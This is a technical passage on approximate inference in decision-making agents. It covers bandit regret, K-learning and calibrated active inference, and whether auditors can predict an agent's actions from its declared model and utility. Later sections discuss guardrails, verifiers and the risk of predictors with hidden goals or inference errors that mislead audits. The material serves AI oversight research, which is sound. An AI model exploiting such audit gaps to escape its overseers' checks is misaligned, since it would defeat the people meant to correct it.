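For the two beliefs above, d is 0 and 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the special case of d in which the "action" is to report a probability distribution and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability reported for the truth. Minimizing it therefore suits an agent whose job is to report its uncertainty, but not necessarily one that has to act.

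Their main example is a nuclear power plant whose operator doesn't know its temperature. The exact posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one near meltdown. The operator must either shut the plant down, at a moderate cost, or keep it running and risk a disaster. If the approximation has to be a single bell curve, minimizing KL(q ‖ p) fits the large peak and misses the small one. Minimizing KL(p ‖ q) matches the posterior's mean and variance, but still underestimates the risk enough to cause the wrong decision. Minimizing d gives a bell curve that leads to the right decision, although it describes the posterior poorly in other respects.

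With two actions, d only separates approximations that lead to the correct decision from those that don't. An approximation that leads to the correct decision may be useless for a different one. In the three-option example, the belief that going right never wins is harmless when the prize is 10. If the prize rises to 30, going right becomes the best option, with an expected reward of 3, but the agent still goes left and loses 1.

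The measure d also can't be computed directly, because it depends on the exact posterior. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues propose an algorithm that alternates between improving the beliefs and improving the action. The simpler of its two versions repeats these steps:

1. Keeping the action fixed, choose the q that minimizes KL(q ‖ p) + (expected loss of the action under q)/M.
2. Keeping q fixed, choose the action with the lowest expected loss under q.

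M is a constant larger than any possible loss. As M grows, the second term in step 1 vanishes and the method becomes ordinary variational inference.

If q is unrestricted, the minimum in step 1 is at q ∝ p × exp(−loss/M), which is the same distribution that control as inference gets by conditioning exactly on success for the currently planned action, with λ = 1/M. Step 1 therefore makes the agent optimistic about whatever it currently plans to do. Suppose the loss in the three-option example is 10 minus the payoff, and M = 11. An agent that starts with right will believe it has a 22% chance of winning, value right at 2.16 and left at 2, and keep going right. With M = 20, the believed chance is 15%, and the agent switches to left. The algorithm can thus get stuck on a bad decision if the loss influences the beliefs too much.

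In their proof-of-concept classification experiments, the loss-calibrated method did better than one that ignored the loss, especially when some mistakes carried much larger losses than others. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) later adapted the idea to expectation propagation, which is based on the mass-covering divergence KL(p ‖ q). *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) instead corrects a network's predictions after inference, so the method works with any inference algorithm.

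### Errors that repeat

The bounds so far assume that the agent's beliefs are fixed. An agent that learns from experience chooses actions based on its beliefs, and those actions determine what it learns. A small error in its beliefs can therefore stop it from collecting the evidence that would correct the error.

The simplest setting for studying this is the *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms" with unknown average rewards. Its *regret* is the total reward it has missed by not always choosing the best arm. When the agent learns successfully, its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average loss per round approaches zero. Linear regret means that it keeps losing reward at a constant rate.

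*Thompson sampling* is a popular method for this problem. In each round, the agent samples an average reward for every arm from its posterior and picks the arm with the highest sample. It therefore explores arms that might be good, but tries them less often as evidence against them builds up. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) examines what happens if the posterior is slightly wrong in every round.

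They measure the error with the *α-divergence*, which is closely related to the Rényi divergence of the same order. They put the exact posterior p first and the approximation q second, so α = 1 gives the mass-covering KL(p ‖ q) and α = 0 gives the mode-seeking KL(q ‖ p). They find that, for any α, keeping the error below a small constant doesn't guarantee successful learning, for reasons that depend on α.

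For α above 0, the agent may explore too much. Suppose the approximation moves a fixed share of the probability that arm 1 is best to arm 2. Even as the exact posterior probability that arm 1 is better approaches 1, the agent keeps choosing arm 2 with a constant probability. If KL(p ‖ q) can be as large as 0.01, this probability can be about 1%. If the arms' mean rewards differ by 0.1, the agent then loses 0.001 per round on average. Regret grows linearly, but slowly when the permitted error is small.

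For α below 1, the agent may explore too little, which can lose it much more reward. Suppose arm 1 is better, but the prior gives a 90% probability that arm 2 is, and trying arm 2 reveals nothing about which arm is better. If the approximation gives zero probability to arm 1 being better, KL(q ‖ p) is only 0.105, but the agent never tries arm 1. It therefore learns nothing that would change the 90%, so the divergence stays at 0.105 and the agent loses the full difference in expected reward between the arms in every round.

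Making the agent occasionally try a random arm fixes the problem. The probability of a random choice can fall toward zero, as long as it falls slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every arm. A probability of 1/t in round t is enough, which averages about 14 random choices over the first million rounds. Phan and colleagues prove that regret then grows more slowly than linearly for any α of 0 or below, even if the permitted error is a large constant.

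This works because a fixed limit on KL(q ‖ p) becomes stricter as the agent learns. Suppose the approximation keeps assigning a 1% probability to arm 2 being better. KL(q ‖ p) is 0.08 when the exact posterior probability is one in a million and 0.22 when it is one in a trillion. It keeps growing, so any fixed limit eventually forces the approximation to lower its probability for arm 2 toward zero. But KL(p ‖ q) stays at about 0.01, so a limit above that allows the agent to keep exploring arm 2 too much, and adding random exploration can't fix this.

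Their simulations show both kinds of failure. In a problem with two arms, one approximation made the posterior 4.5 times too wide and another made it less than a third of its correct width. Over 100 rounds, both led to more regret than exact Thompson sampling. Forced exploration helped the agent whose posterior was too narrow but not the one whose posterior was too wide. In a problem with 50 arms, forced exploration also helped an agent that used mean-field beliefs. That agent did much better when its beliefs were based on data collected by exact Thompson sampling, which suggests that its main problem was the data it gathered.

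These theorems concern the worst approximation that satisfies a given limit, and Phan and colleagues stress that low regret is still possible. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2024) shows that limiting the error in two ways at once is enough to achieve it when an arm's average reward is a linear function of known features. The paper requires one α-divergence with α above 1 and another with α below 0 to stay below a constant. The first limit keeps the approximation from giving too little probability to parameter values that are plausible under the exact posterior, and the second keeps it from giving too much to values that are implausible.

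Under both limits, the bound on regret after T rounds has the same order as for exact Thompson sampling, d^(3/2)√T up to logarithmic factors. The limits don't have to be small, but larger errors increase the constants. For a Gaussian posterior, one factor in the bound rises from about 6 with exact inference to about 119 when the limit is 1 and the first α is 2. Part of this increase comes from the proof method, since the same formula gives about 40 when the error is zero.

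Approximate and exact agents performed similarly in the experiments, which lasted up to 1,000 rounds with up to 20 features. The two bell curves in Phan and colleagues' example also satisfy both limits for suitable values of α, because they narrow in proportion to the exact posterior. The extra regret from using them over 100 rounds therefore probably comes from larger constants, not a permanent loss. In harder problems, a designer who can't compute the exact posterior usually can't check whether either limit holds.

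### Why control as inference fails to explore

Forced exploration is a general safeguard, but it does not account for how much the agent could learn from each action. Control as inference has the same weakness. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) traces it to how the framework treats an unknown reward.

In their example, an agent has N actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. All the other actions give slightly less than 1. The agent should try action 2 once and then stick with whichever of the first two actions is better. Compared with knowing the better action from the start, this loses 3 if action 2 gives −2 and nothing if it gives 2, an average of 1.5.

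The standard form of control as inference replaces the unknown reward with its average, which is 0 for action 2. Action 2 then looks worse than all the others, so the agent rarely tries it. Action 2 has a 50% probability of being the best, but the posterior probability that the agent computes is a different quantity. O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that the terms "optimality" and "posterior" hide this difference.

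Their alternative, *K-learning*, makes only a small change to the formula. Instead of exponentiating the average reward, it averages the exponentiated reward over what the agent doesn't know. For ten actions, the probability of trying action 2 in the first round is:

| λ | Control as inference | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.0005% | 99.9% |

Raising λ, which Levine recommends to reduce the downside of the entropy bonus, makes the standard agent less likely to explore. At λ = 10, it would need about 200,000 rounds on average to try action 2 for the first time. Raising λ makes a K-learning agent more likely to explore.

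K-learning averages exponentials, as exact conditioning does. Here, however, the agent is optimistic about what it does not know rather than about chance, and trying action 2 once removes that ignorance.

In problems with several steps, K-learning treats the two kinds of uncertainty separately. It takes the ordinary expected value over next states and adds a bonus of σ²λ/(2n) to the reward of each action, where n is how often the agent has tried that action in that state and σ is a constant. The bonus resembles the (λ/2) × variance term that makes exact conditioning favor gambles, but it shrinks as the agent learns. K-learning also adjusts λ on a schedule. Its regret bound matches the best known bound for Thompson sampling up to logarithmic factors.

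O'Donoghue and colleagues compared the methods in the example with a difference of 0.001 between action 1 and the inferior actions. Average total regret was 2 for Thompson sampling and at most 2.2 for K-learning, regardless of the number of actions. Regret for *soft Q-learning*, a standard version of control as inference, grew in proportion to the number of actions even with the best possible λ, and would typically grow exponentially.

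Another test, DeepSea, uses a square grid of N rows. The agent moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, but only an agent that goes right at every step reaches the reward. An agent that moves at random succeeds once in 2ᴺ attempts, or about once in a million for 20 rows. Thompson sampling and K-learning learned to solve large grids, but soft Q-learning did not. The results were similar when neural networks estimated the values.

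O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that control as inference can still work well on problems where exploration is easy. Other methods also repair the framework. According to Kandemir and Çelikok, VAPOR (2023), like K-learning, adds a term for the agent's uncertainty, and both have sublinear regret when averaged over a prior on possible problems. EUBRL (2026) adds a separate variable for uncertainty and has a guarantee that holds with high probability on every problem, not only on average.

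### Information gain shrinks too fast

Active inference still has the problem, even though expected free energy rewards an agent for learning. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this reward shrinks too quickly. After N visits to a state and action, the expected information from another visit shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the error in the agent's estimate of the action's value shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N.

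Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability close to one half, and 0 otherwise. After 100 tries, another try provides about 0.005 nats of information, and the estimated reward is typically off by about 0.05. After 10,000 tries, the information falls to about 0.00005 nats and the typical error to about 0.005. If the designer values one nat as much as 10 units of reward, the information bonus equals the typical error after 100 tries but is only a tenth of it after 10,000. With a higher value per nat, the bonus still falls below the typical error, but after more tries.

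An agent can therefore permanently abandon the best action. Suppose the best action gives unusually poor results at first. The agent underestimates it, and the bonus for learning more is too small to make up for the error. If the agent always takes the action with the highest score, it switches to another action and never collects the data that would correct its estimate. Kandemir and Çelikok construct a problem with four states, two actions and two steps where this happens with a probability of at least 1 in 24, so expected regret grows linearly. The problem depends on how much the agent values information, and for any fixed weight on information there is a problem in which the agent fails.

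Choosing actions at random according to their scores, as active-inference agents usually do, prevents this lock-out but not linear regret. If the reward scale is fixed, the probability of each action stays above some minimum, so the agent keeps making mistakes even after it has learned everything. The same is true of control as inference.

The bonus that expected free energy gives to unpredictable outcomes doesn't disappear with learning either. In the three-option example at λ = 1, it adds 0.69 to left's expected reward of 2. If the agent could take a guaranteed reward of 2.5, it would still go left and lose an average of 0.5 each time, even though it knows the odds exactly. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this bonus alone can cause linear regret in an agent that knows the true model and the true rewards.

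Their repair, *calibrated active inference*, removes the term for unpredictable states and replaces the remaining information gain with its square root. In the example of the unknown probability, the square root is 0.07 after 100 tries and 0.007 after 10,000, staying at about 1.4 times the typical error. Pinsker's inequality justifies the square root. It implies that an error in the agent's beliefs can change an expected value by at most the span of the possible values times √(KL/2). The repaired bonus is therefore the square root of the information gain times that span and a slowly growing logarithmic factor, plus a smaller correction. An exponent above one half can lead to lock-out, while one below it makes the agent explore too much.

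The repaired agent takes the action with the highest score, and its regret after T steps grows in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors. This guarantee is weaker than that of Bayes-UCBVI, an established method whose bonus comes from an optimistic quantile of each action's value. The bound for calibrated active inference is larger by a factor of the square root of the number of states that can follow an action, so with 100 possible next states it is ten times as large. It is larger because information gain measures uncertainty about all the next-state probabilities, including those that don't affect the value. For an agent with a fixed reward, Kandemir and Çelikok therefore find no advantage in seeking information instead of tracking the uncertainty of values directly.

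This changes if the goals vary and someone chooses them after seeing the agent's data. Bayes-UCBVI can then permanently stop taking the best action, because its bonus is reliable for any one fixed goal but not for a goal chosen to exploit its errors. Calibrated active inference with a uniform prior remains optimistic for every possible goal at once, as do older methods that place a confidence region around all the next-state probabilities. In the hardest problems, the regret of active inference is about √S times its regret with a fixed goal, where S is the number of states. An agent that also treated past goals as evidence about the world could reduce this factor to about the fourth root of S, but active inference takes its preferences as given and learns nothing from them.

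## Whether the declared utility and model predict the agent's behavior

A planning-as-inference agent has an explicit model of the world and explicit preferences. Someone who inspects the agent in the three-option example can find the options, odds and payoffs and calculate that left has the highest expected reward. The agent may still not go left, because approximate inference can change which action it chooses.

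### The auditing claim

*Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023) is the most ambitious version of this idea. It proposes replacing "black box" neural networks with systems built around an explicit generative model, which describes how hidden states of the world cause observations. Each factor in such a model has a label, so its contribution "can be read directly off its structure". The paper argues that committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem", because people can then directly inspect the agent's beliefs and how it updates them. It also proposes extra levels that take the agent's own inferences as data, so that the agent can report why it made a decision, perhaps using a large language model to word the report.

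An active-inference system is easier to audit than an ordinary network. If a network turns down a loan application, an auditor can learn little from its weights about why. An active-inference system might have a variable for income, a table linking income to repayment, and a list of preferred outcomes, and the auditor could find a mistake in any of them. But Albarracin and colleagues argue for their design without testing it, and they don't discuss how approximate inference might change a decision. All seven are affiliated with the VERSES Research Lab, and they disclose that they contribute to the standards group whose modeling methods they recommend.

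Reading an agent's objective could be useful even if its individual actions are unpredictable. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) quotes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar neighborhood. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. According to the paper, this advantage should grow, because agents may become much more complicated while human objectives stay about as complex as they are now.

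In its strongest form, the auditing claim is that the model and utility are readable and the agent takes the action that is best under them, so anyone who works out that action knows what the agent will do. Albarracin and colleagues don't go quite this far, since they count belief updating among the things an auditor can inspect.

### The counterargument

An agent's choice can be written as

action = D(I(M, U))

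where M is the model, U the utility, I the inference procedure that turns them into a distribution, and D the readout that turns the distribution into an action. The counterargument has three steps:

1. The action depends on M, U, I and D.
2. Two agents can have the same M and U but act differently because I or D differs.
3. M and U therefore don't determine the action.

The three-option example establishes step 2. At λ = 1, an agent that conditions exactly on success goes right. An agent that holds the dynamics fixed and minimizes KL(q ‖ p) goes left most often. If it minimizes the divergence of order 2 instead, its most probable action is down.

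By using the whole model, the auditor in this example could correctly predict that the exactly conditioned agent will go right. In control as inference, the graphical model includes the optimality variable and the reward scale, so the auditor can compute the posterior given success. This resolves the query mismatch, but it doesn't let the auditor predict the action of the agent that goes left. That agent has the same graphical model and the same λ, and the diagram doesn't show that its beliefs about the dynamics have to stay fixed.

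An auditor who reads only part of an active inference agent's model can also mispredict its actions. The model that Albarracin and colleagues describe for choosing actions has one vector for preferred outcomes and another for preferred courses of action, which works like a set of habits. Suppose the agent in the three-option example has a habit of going right, with prior probabilities of 80% for right and 10% each for left and down. With the expected free energies at λ = 1, it goes right 63% of the time and left 31%. An auditor who reads only the outcome preferences would expect it to go left, but one who also reads the habits can predict the result.

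The counterargument shows only that the model and utility can fail to determine the action, not that they usually fail. If one option is far better than the others, moderate errors in the agent's beliefs don't change its choice. Many differences between inference procedures also disappear when outcomes are certain. The auditing claim is weakest when outcomes depend on chance and the options are close in value. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about world models in general: accurate predictions don't establish that a system is safe, because the system can also make errors when it evaluates plans, carries them out or updates itself.

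### Reading the inference settings as well

An auditor who can also read I and D can reproduce every action exactly by running the program with the same inputs and random seed, but the same is true of a neural network. If the auditor has to run the agent to find out what it will do, the readable model no longer lets the auditor predict behavior without testing. It still makes testing much more useful, because it suggests which situations to test and lets the auditor calculate what the agent should have done.

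Yoshua Bengio and coauthors point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the rules of Go fit on a page, but optimal play is computationally infeasible and strong play requires large neural networks. Someone who knows the rules and the goal can predict that a strong program will beat a beginner, but not which move it will make next.

This kind of prediction assumes that the agent is good at pursuing its declared goal, just as Yudkowsky assumes that his friend can find the airport. An approximate planner may not be good at pursuing its goal. The exactly conditioned agent at λ = 1 earns an average reward of 1.01 when 2 is available, so an auditor who expected it to earn a high reward would be wrong about the outcome as well as the action.

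An auditor who knows every setting except the random seed also can't predict each action with certainty. An agent that simulates each of the three options ten times and picks the one with the highest average reward goes left 80% of the time, so even the best prediction, "left", is wrong one time in five. The auditor can still predict how often the agent will choose each option. That may be enough for an agent that makes many small decisions, but it is less reassuring if one wrong action could do serious damage.

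### Biases that act like a different utility

Some inference procedures affect an agent's choices in the same way as a change in its utility. An auditor can then replace the declared utility with an *effective utility*, which would lead to the same choices if the agent maximized that utility's expected value using the true probabilities.

For example, if the agent uses a Rényi divergence of order α > 1, with fixed dynamics and the agent's distribution as the first argument, the effective utility of a payoff r is −exp(−(α − 1)λr). At λ = 1 and α = 2, its expected value is −0.90 for right, −0.51 for left and −0.37 for down, so down is the most probable action. The formula isn't specific to these options, so the auditor can also use it to predict choices among other gambles.

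The translation is more complicated in problems with many steps. Ito and Kashima show that their agent's objective also includes the log-probability of its own actions, so a utility over payoffs alone doesn't fully describe it. Kataoka and colleagues prove the equivalence in continuous time, but only for risk attitudes that correspond to a positive order. At a given reward scale, this excludes agents more risk-seeking than one that conditions exactly on success.

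A utility that gives a reward of 1 to every action an agent took and 0 to every other action always fits the agent's past behavior, but it only lists what the agent did. An effective utility is informative if it also predicts what the agent will do in new situations.

An agent that uses very few samples may have no effective utility at all. Consider three options, each with three equally likely payoffs:

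- A pays 2, 4 or 9.
- B pays 1, 6 or 8.
- C pays 3, 5 or 7.

Options A, B and C each have an average payoff of 5. When offered two of them, the agent simulates each one once and takes the option with the higher result. It chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 5/9. A utility function would give each option a single expected value, so to match these choices, A's value would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's, which is impossible.

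| Procedure | Does a utility over payoffs reproduce its most probable choice? |
|---|---|
| Exact conditioning, one decision | Yes, exp(λ × payoff) |
| Rényi fit with fixed dynamics, one decision | Yes, with a formula that depends on α and λ |
| MAP inference | No, adding an irrelevant colored light to the model can change the choice |
| Full mean-field beliefs | No, the choice can depend on the agent's initial intention |
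| One simulation per option | No, the choices can form a cycle |
| Learned policy network | Not in general, the choice can depend on which situations appeared in training |

When the declared utility and model don't predict the agent's behavior, the auditor needs a description of the inference procedure. Calling such an agent "cautious" or "greedy" may fit the cases the auditor has seen but not the next one.

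### What behavior reveals about the planner

An auditor could instead try to infer the agent's utility from its behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this can't separate an agent's utility from its planning method. The paper is about machines that try to learn human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

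"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) defines a planner p as any function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's behavior if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's policy. The observer is assumed to know the environment and what the agent does in every state, so further observation would add nothing. The paper's first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns π, which proves the theorem.

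This planner looks contrived, so an observer might try to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that the simplest explanations include several absurd ones:

- The agent is indifferent to everything and follows π anyway.
- The agent maximizes its immediate reward, and its reward is 1 whenever it does what π prescribes.
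- The agent *minimizes* its immediate reward, and its reward is −1 whenever it does what π prescribes.

A short program can build each of these pairs from π, so no pair is much longer than the simplest explanation that fits. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward gives another explanation of about the same length. An agent that goes left in the three-option example could therefore like money and be good at getting it, or dislike money and be equally bad at avoiding it.

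Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify each of the agent's biases and its strength. Their results also assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conclude that the observer needs more than the observations and must also assume something about what the agent wants or how it plans.

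Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could give worse estimates of the person's reward function than ignoring the behavior. But if the observer had the correct model of the bias, biased behavior could reveal more about the reward function than perfectly rational behavior. In the three-option example, an agent that always takes the best option reveals only that left is best. An agent known to sample its actions from structured inference at λ = 1 goes left 58% of the time and right 21%, so an observer can also estimate the difference between the two expected rewards, which is the logarithm of that ratio, about 1.

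Declaring the utility removes one of the two unknowns, but this alone rules out no behavior, because the theorem provides a planner for any combination of declared utility and policy. Once the model is also known, each action provides evidence about the planner. If the agent repeatedly goes right in the three-option example, it isn't maximizing expected reward.

The auditor can also design tests to tell planners apart. At λ = 0.1, a MAP agent goes down, and so does an agent that holds the dynamics fixed, minimizes the Rényi divergence of order 8 and takes the most probable action. Adding the irrelevant colored light to the model makes only the MAP agent switch to right. Some differences between planners don't matter for prediction. Ito and Kashima derive risk-sensitive control once from Rényi divergence and once from Rényi entropy, and the optimal policies have the same structure.

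All of this requires the program to use the declared utility. If that utility appears only in the documentation, the auditor again has two unknowns.

### Proposals that rely on a neural network for inference

Bengio and coauthors propose *Scientist AI*, an AI system with two parts. A world model generates theories about causes and effects, written as logical statements, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. People should be able to understand the theories, but they write that the inference machine, a neural network, "does not need to be as interpretable".

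Scientist AI answers questions instead of pursuing goals, so it isn't a planning-as-inference agent. It can still affect actions if it serves as a *guardrail*, which blocks another system's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. Given the world model, each question has one correct probability, so a perfectly trained inference machine would have no freedom in its answers. Bengio and coauthors acknowledge that real training won't be perfect, and they consider two kinds of error.

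The network may have found the right theory but estimated its details slightly wrong. One suggested remedy is to calculate a confidence interval and make the guardrail stricter to allow for the error. If the limit for harm is 1% and the estimate could be off by half a percentage point, the guardrail should accept only estimates below 0.5%.

The network may also have missed a theory, which is harder to detect. Suppose it estimates a 0.4% chance of harm but has overlooked a theory that should have a probability of 5%, and that harm is 50% likely if this theory is true. The correct estimate is then about 2.9%. A confidence interval based on what the network has learned may be narrow and still exclude this value. Bengio and coauthors recommend giving the system all the theories that human scientists have proposed, but they say nothing can guarantee that it will find every good one.

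The inference machine can also affect the world model that the auditor reads. The system judges a theory by estimating how well it explains the data, and it may use the inference machine to make that estimate. Bengio and coauthors note that the system will then tend to underrate theories that require a lot of computation. Suppose two theories are equally likely at first and give the data probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. The first should end up with a probability of 67%. If the inference machine estimates the first figure as 0.005, a quarter of its true value, the first theory ends up with 33% instead. The auditor would then see a readable model that ranks the theories in the wrong order.

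*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a safety argument for the part of the system that makes predictions. It considers harms that would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, or a few very large ones. Its main theorem bounds the probability of training a dangerous predictor by C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training loss, before training favors any of them, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and training could increase it a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million.

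Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because dangerous predictors need a rare pattern of errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. The theorem doesn't give values for either. It also doesn't cover mistakes caused only by too little data or computation, which are the kind approximate inference makes. For these, they rely on wider safety margins and on withholding answers when uncertainty is large. Their argument is about whether the predictor has hidden goals, so even if it is correct, the guardrail's individual decisions may still be unpredictable.

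*AI and World Models* (2026) criticizes the use of neural networks in both parts of Scientist AI, because nobody can prove general results about them without a tractable theory of how they work. The paper also says that verifying a Bayesian inference is easier than producing one. This is true of some checks. In the three-option example at λ = 1, an auditor needs only the odds and payoffs of two outcomes to confirm that the exact posterior should make "go right and win 10" about 81 times as probable as "go left and win 4". But an agent that has left out "go right and win 10" can pass every such check on the remaining outcomes. To find the omission, the auditor has to search the outcomes that the agent didn't consider.

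Another approach is to check the action instead of predicting it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. Suppose the specification for the three-option example limits the chance of earning nothing to 60%. That chance is 90% for right, 50% for left and zero for down. A verifier that checks each choice will block right, whichever inference procedure selected it.

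This avoids much of the counterargument, although the auditor still doesn't know whether the agent will choose left or down. The guarantee must also cover the system that acts, so if an agent replans after each step, the verifier must either check every new choice or prove something about all the choices the planner could make. The guarantee holds only to the extent that the world model is accurate. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) therefore proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a symbolic version that software can analyze, and that they measure and correct departures from the specification as they learn.

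### What an audit would contain

An audit meant to predict an agent's behavior has to cover the inference procedure and the readout as well as the model and utility, and it can miss something in any of them.

| Item | What the auditor needs to establish | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Query | What the agent conditions on or maximizes, and how this treats luck | The approximation may not answer the stated query |
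| Divergence | Its order, and which distribution comes first | The optimizer may stop before it reaches the minimum |
| Family | Which variables the beliefs treat as independent, and whether beliefs about the dynamics can vary | A family that works in one problem may fail in another |
| Budget | The number of samples, the planning depth and the number of updates in actual use | Rare outcomes may not appear in any test |
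| Initialization | The starting beliefs, and whether other starting points lead to other actions | Every starting point may lead to the same mistake |
| Readout | Whether the agent samples, takes the most probable action or averages | A sensible readout can't repair a bad distribution |
| Exact comparison | How the agent's choices differ from exact answers in small problems | Some errors appear only in larger problems |
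| Calibration | Whether events happen as often as the agent expects | Good averages can hide errors in particular situations |

For the exact comparison, the auditor should calculate the exact posterior and the action with the highest expected reward. If the agent matches the posterior but takes a worse action, the problem is in the query or the readout. If it departs from the posterior and takes the best action, as structured inference does in the three-option example, the approximation is helping. An auditor who measured only the distance from the posterior would rate the agent that gambles highest.

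The small problems should include the features that cause trouble in large ones. An auditor can't learn an agent's attitude to risk from tests without chance, or learn from tests with a single decision whether the agent plans to react to what it observes. Passing a test on a tree-shaped model is no evidence of how Bethe beliefs behave on a model with loops. For problems too large to solve exactly, the auditor can sometimes compare the agent's average reward with an upper bound on the best achievable reward, although a large gap may only mean that the bound is loose.

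The auditor can check the budget by doubling the number of samples and seeing whether the choices change. This works well for the agent that averages exp(reward) in the three-option example, because it goes right noticeably more often as the budget grows. It works badly when the outcome that matters is rare. If going right instead pays 20 with a probability of 1 in 1,000, doubling the budget from 50 to 100 simulations raises the chance that the agent goes right from about 5% to 10%. In 20 test runs at each budget, the auditor would expect to see the agent go right once and then twice, and could easily dismiss the difference as noise.

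The effective sample size can be misleading for the same reason. With ten simulations of each option in the original example, a value of 1.03 correctly indicates that the result depends on a single win for right. If none of the simulations of right wins and the other results are the same, the value improves to 6.6 because the sample has missed the outcome that dominates the exact posterior.

Calibration checks compare the agent's beliefs with what happens. They quickly expose an agent that conditions exactly on success and treats the resulting beliefs as forecasts, because it is almost certain of winning after going right but wins only about once in ten attempts. To test inference separately from the world model, the auditor can generate data from the agent's own model, so that the model is correct and the true values are known. The agent's 80% intervals should then contain the true value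 about 80% of the time. If they contain it much less often, the agent's approximation is overconfident.

An agent can pass such tests and still choose badly. Suppose going right wins 30% of the time in one third of situations and never wins in the rest. An agent that always believes the chance of winning is 10% is correct on average, but it goes left in the situations where going right is worth 3.

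For a learned network, the auditor may have to test many situations. If 300 independent tests reveal no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This bound applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests, so it doesn't cover situations that someone chose because the network handles them badly, or an environment that has changed since the audit.

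### Whether people can make the prediction

No published study appears to have asked people to predict a planning-as-inference or active-inference agent's behavior from its model and utility. Experiments on related tasks suggest that explicit, readable descriptions aren't always easy to use.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people could check rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system may behave over time. The 62 participants saw a starting position in a simple game of capture the flag and a set of rules for one team. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey them, and they received extra money for correct answers.

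Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the cases were valid, so answering "always wins" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants were especially likely to approve rules that allowed their team to lose, which is a dangerous mistake in a safety audit. Translating the rules into English or showing them as a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident, and participants in general were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

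The task was harder in one respect than predicting an agent, because participants had to consider every permitted plan instead of one choice. They also had no software to search for a losing plan, though a professional auditor would probably use some. The study is therefore better evidence against relying on reading alone than against auditing in general. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

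People do better when they get explanations designed for them. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants saw a floor map and a simulated robot's plan, and could ask for map details they didn't know. Most of them correctly judged whether the plan was valid and optimal. But judging a plan they had already seen is easier than predicting one. The explanations also addressed differences between their map and the robot's, not errors in the robot's inference.

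People who know an agent's utility may still be unable to work out its behavior. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that people can struggle to derive the best behavior from a numerical reward function, especially one with many features, and cites earlier work in which demonstrations helped. Some experiments instead test whether people can infer the utility from the behavior. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), participants saw explanations of what an agent did on a simulated highway and had to predict which of two rewards it prioritized. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) reviewed this kind of work and found no comprehensive way to measure how well people understand a reward function.

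People who write a utility also have to imagine how the agent will respond to it. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) models someone who approves a reward function if every policy they think the robot could select under it meets their expectations. The robot may select a different policy because it has a different model of the task. The paper proves that in some cases no reward function can both meet the person's expectations and work under the robot's model. In its example, a person rewards the robot for pressing the button they believe leads to the goal, but a different button works. The person would reject any reward function that gets the robot to the goal, because it never leads to the behavior they expect.
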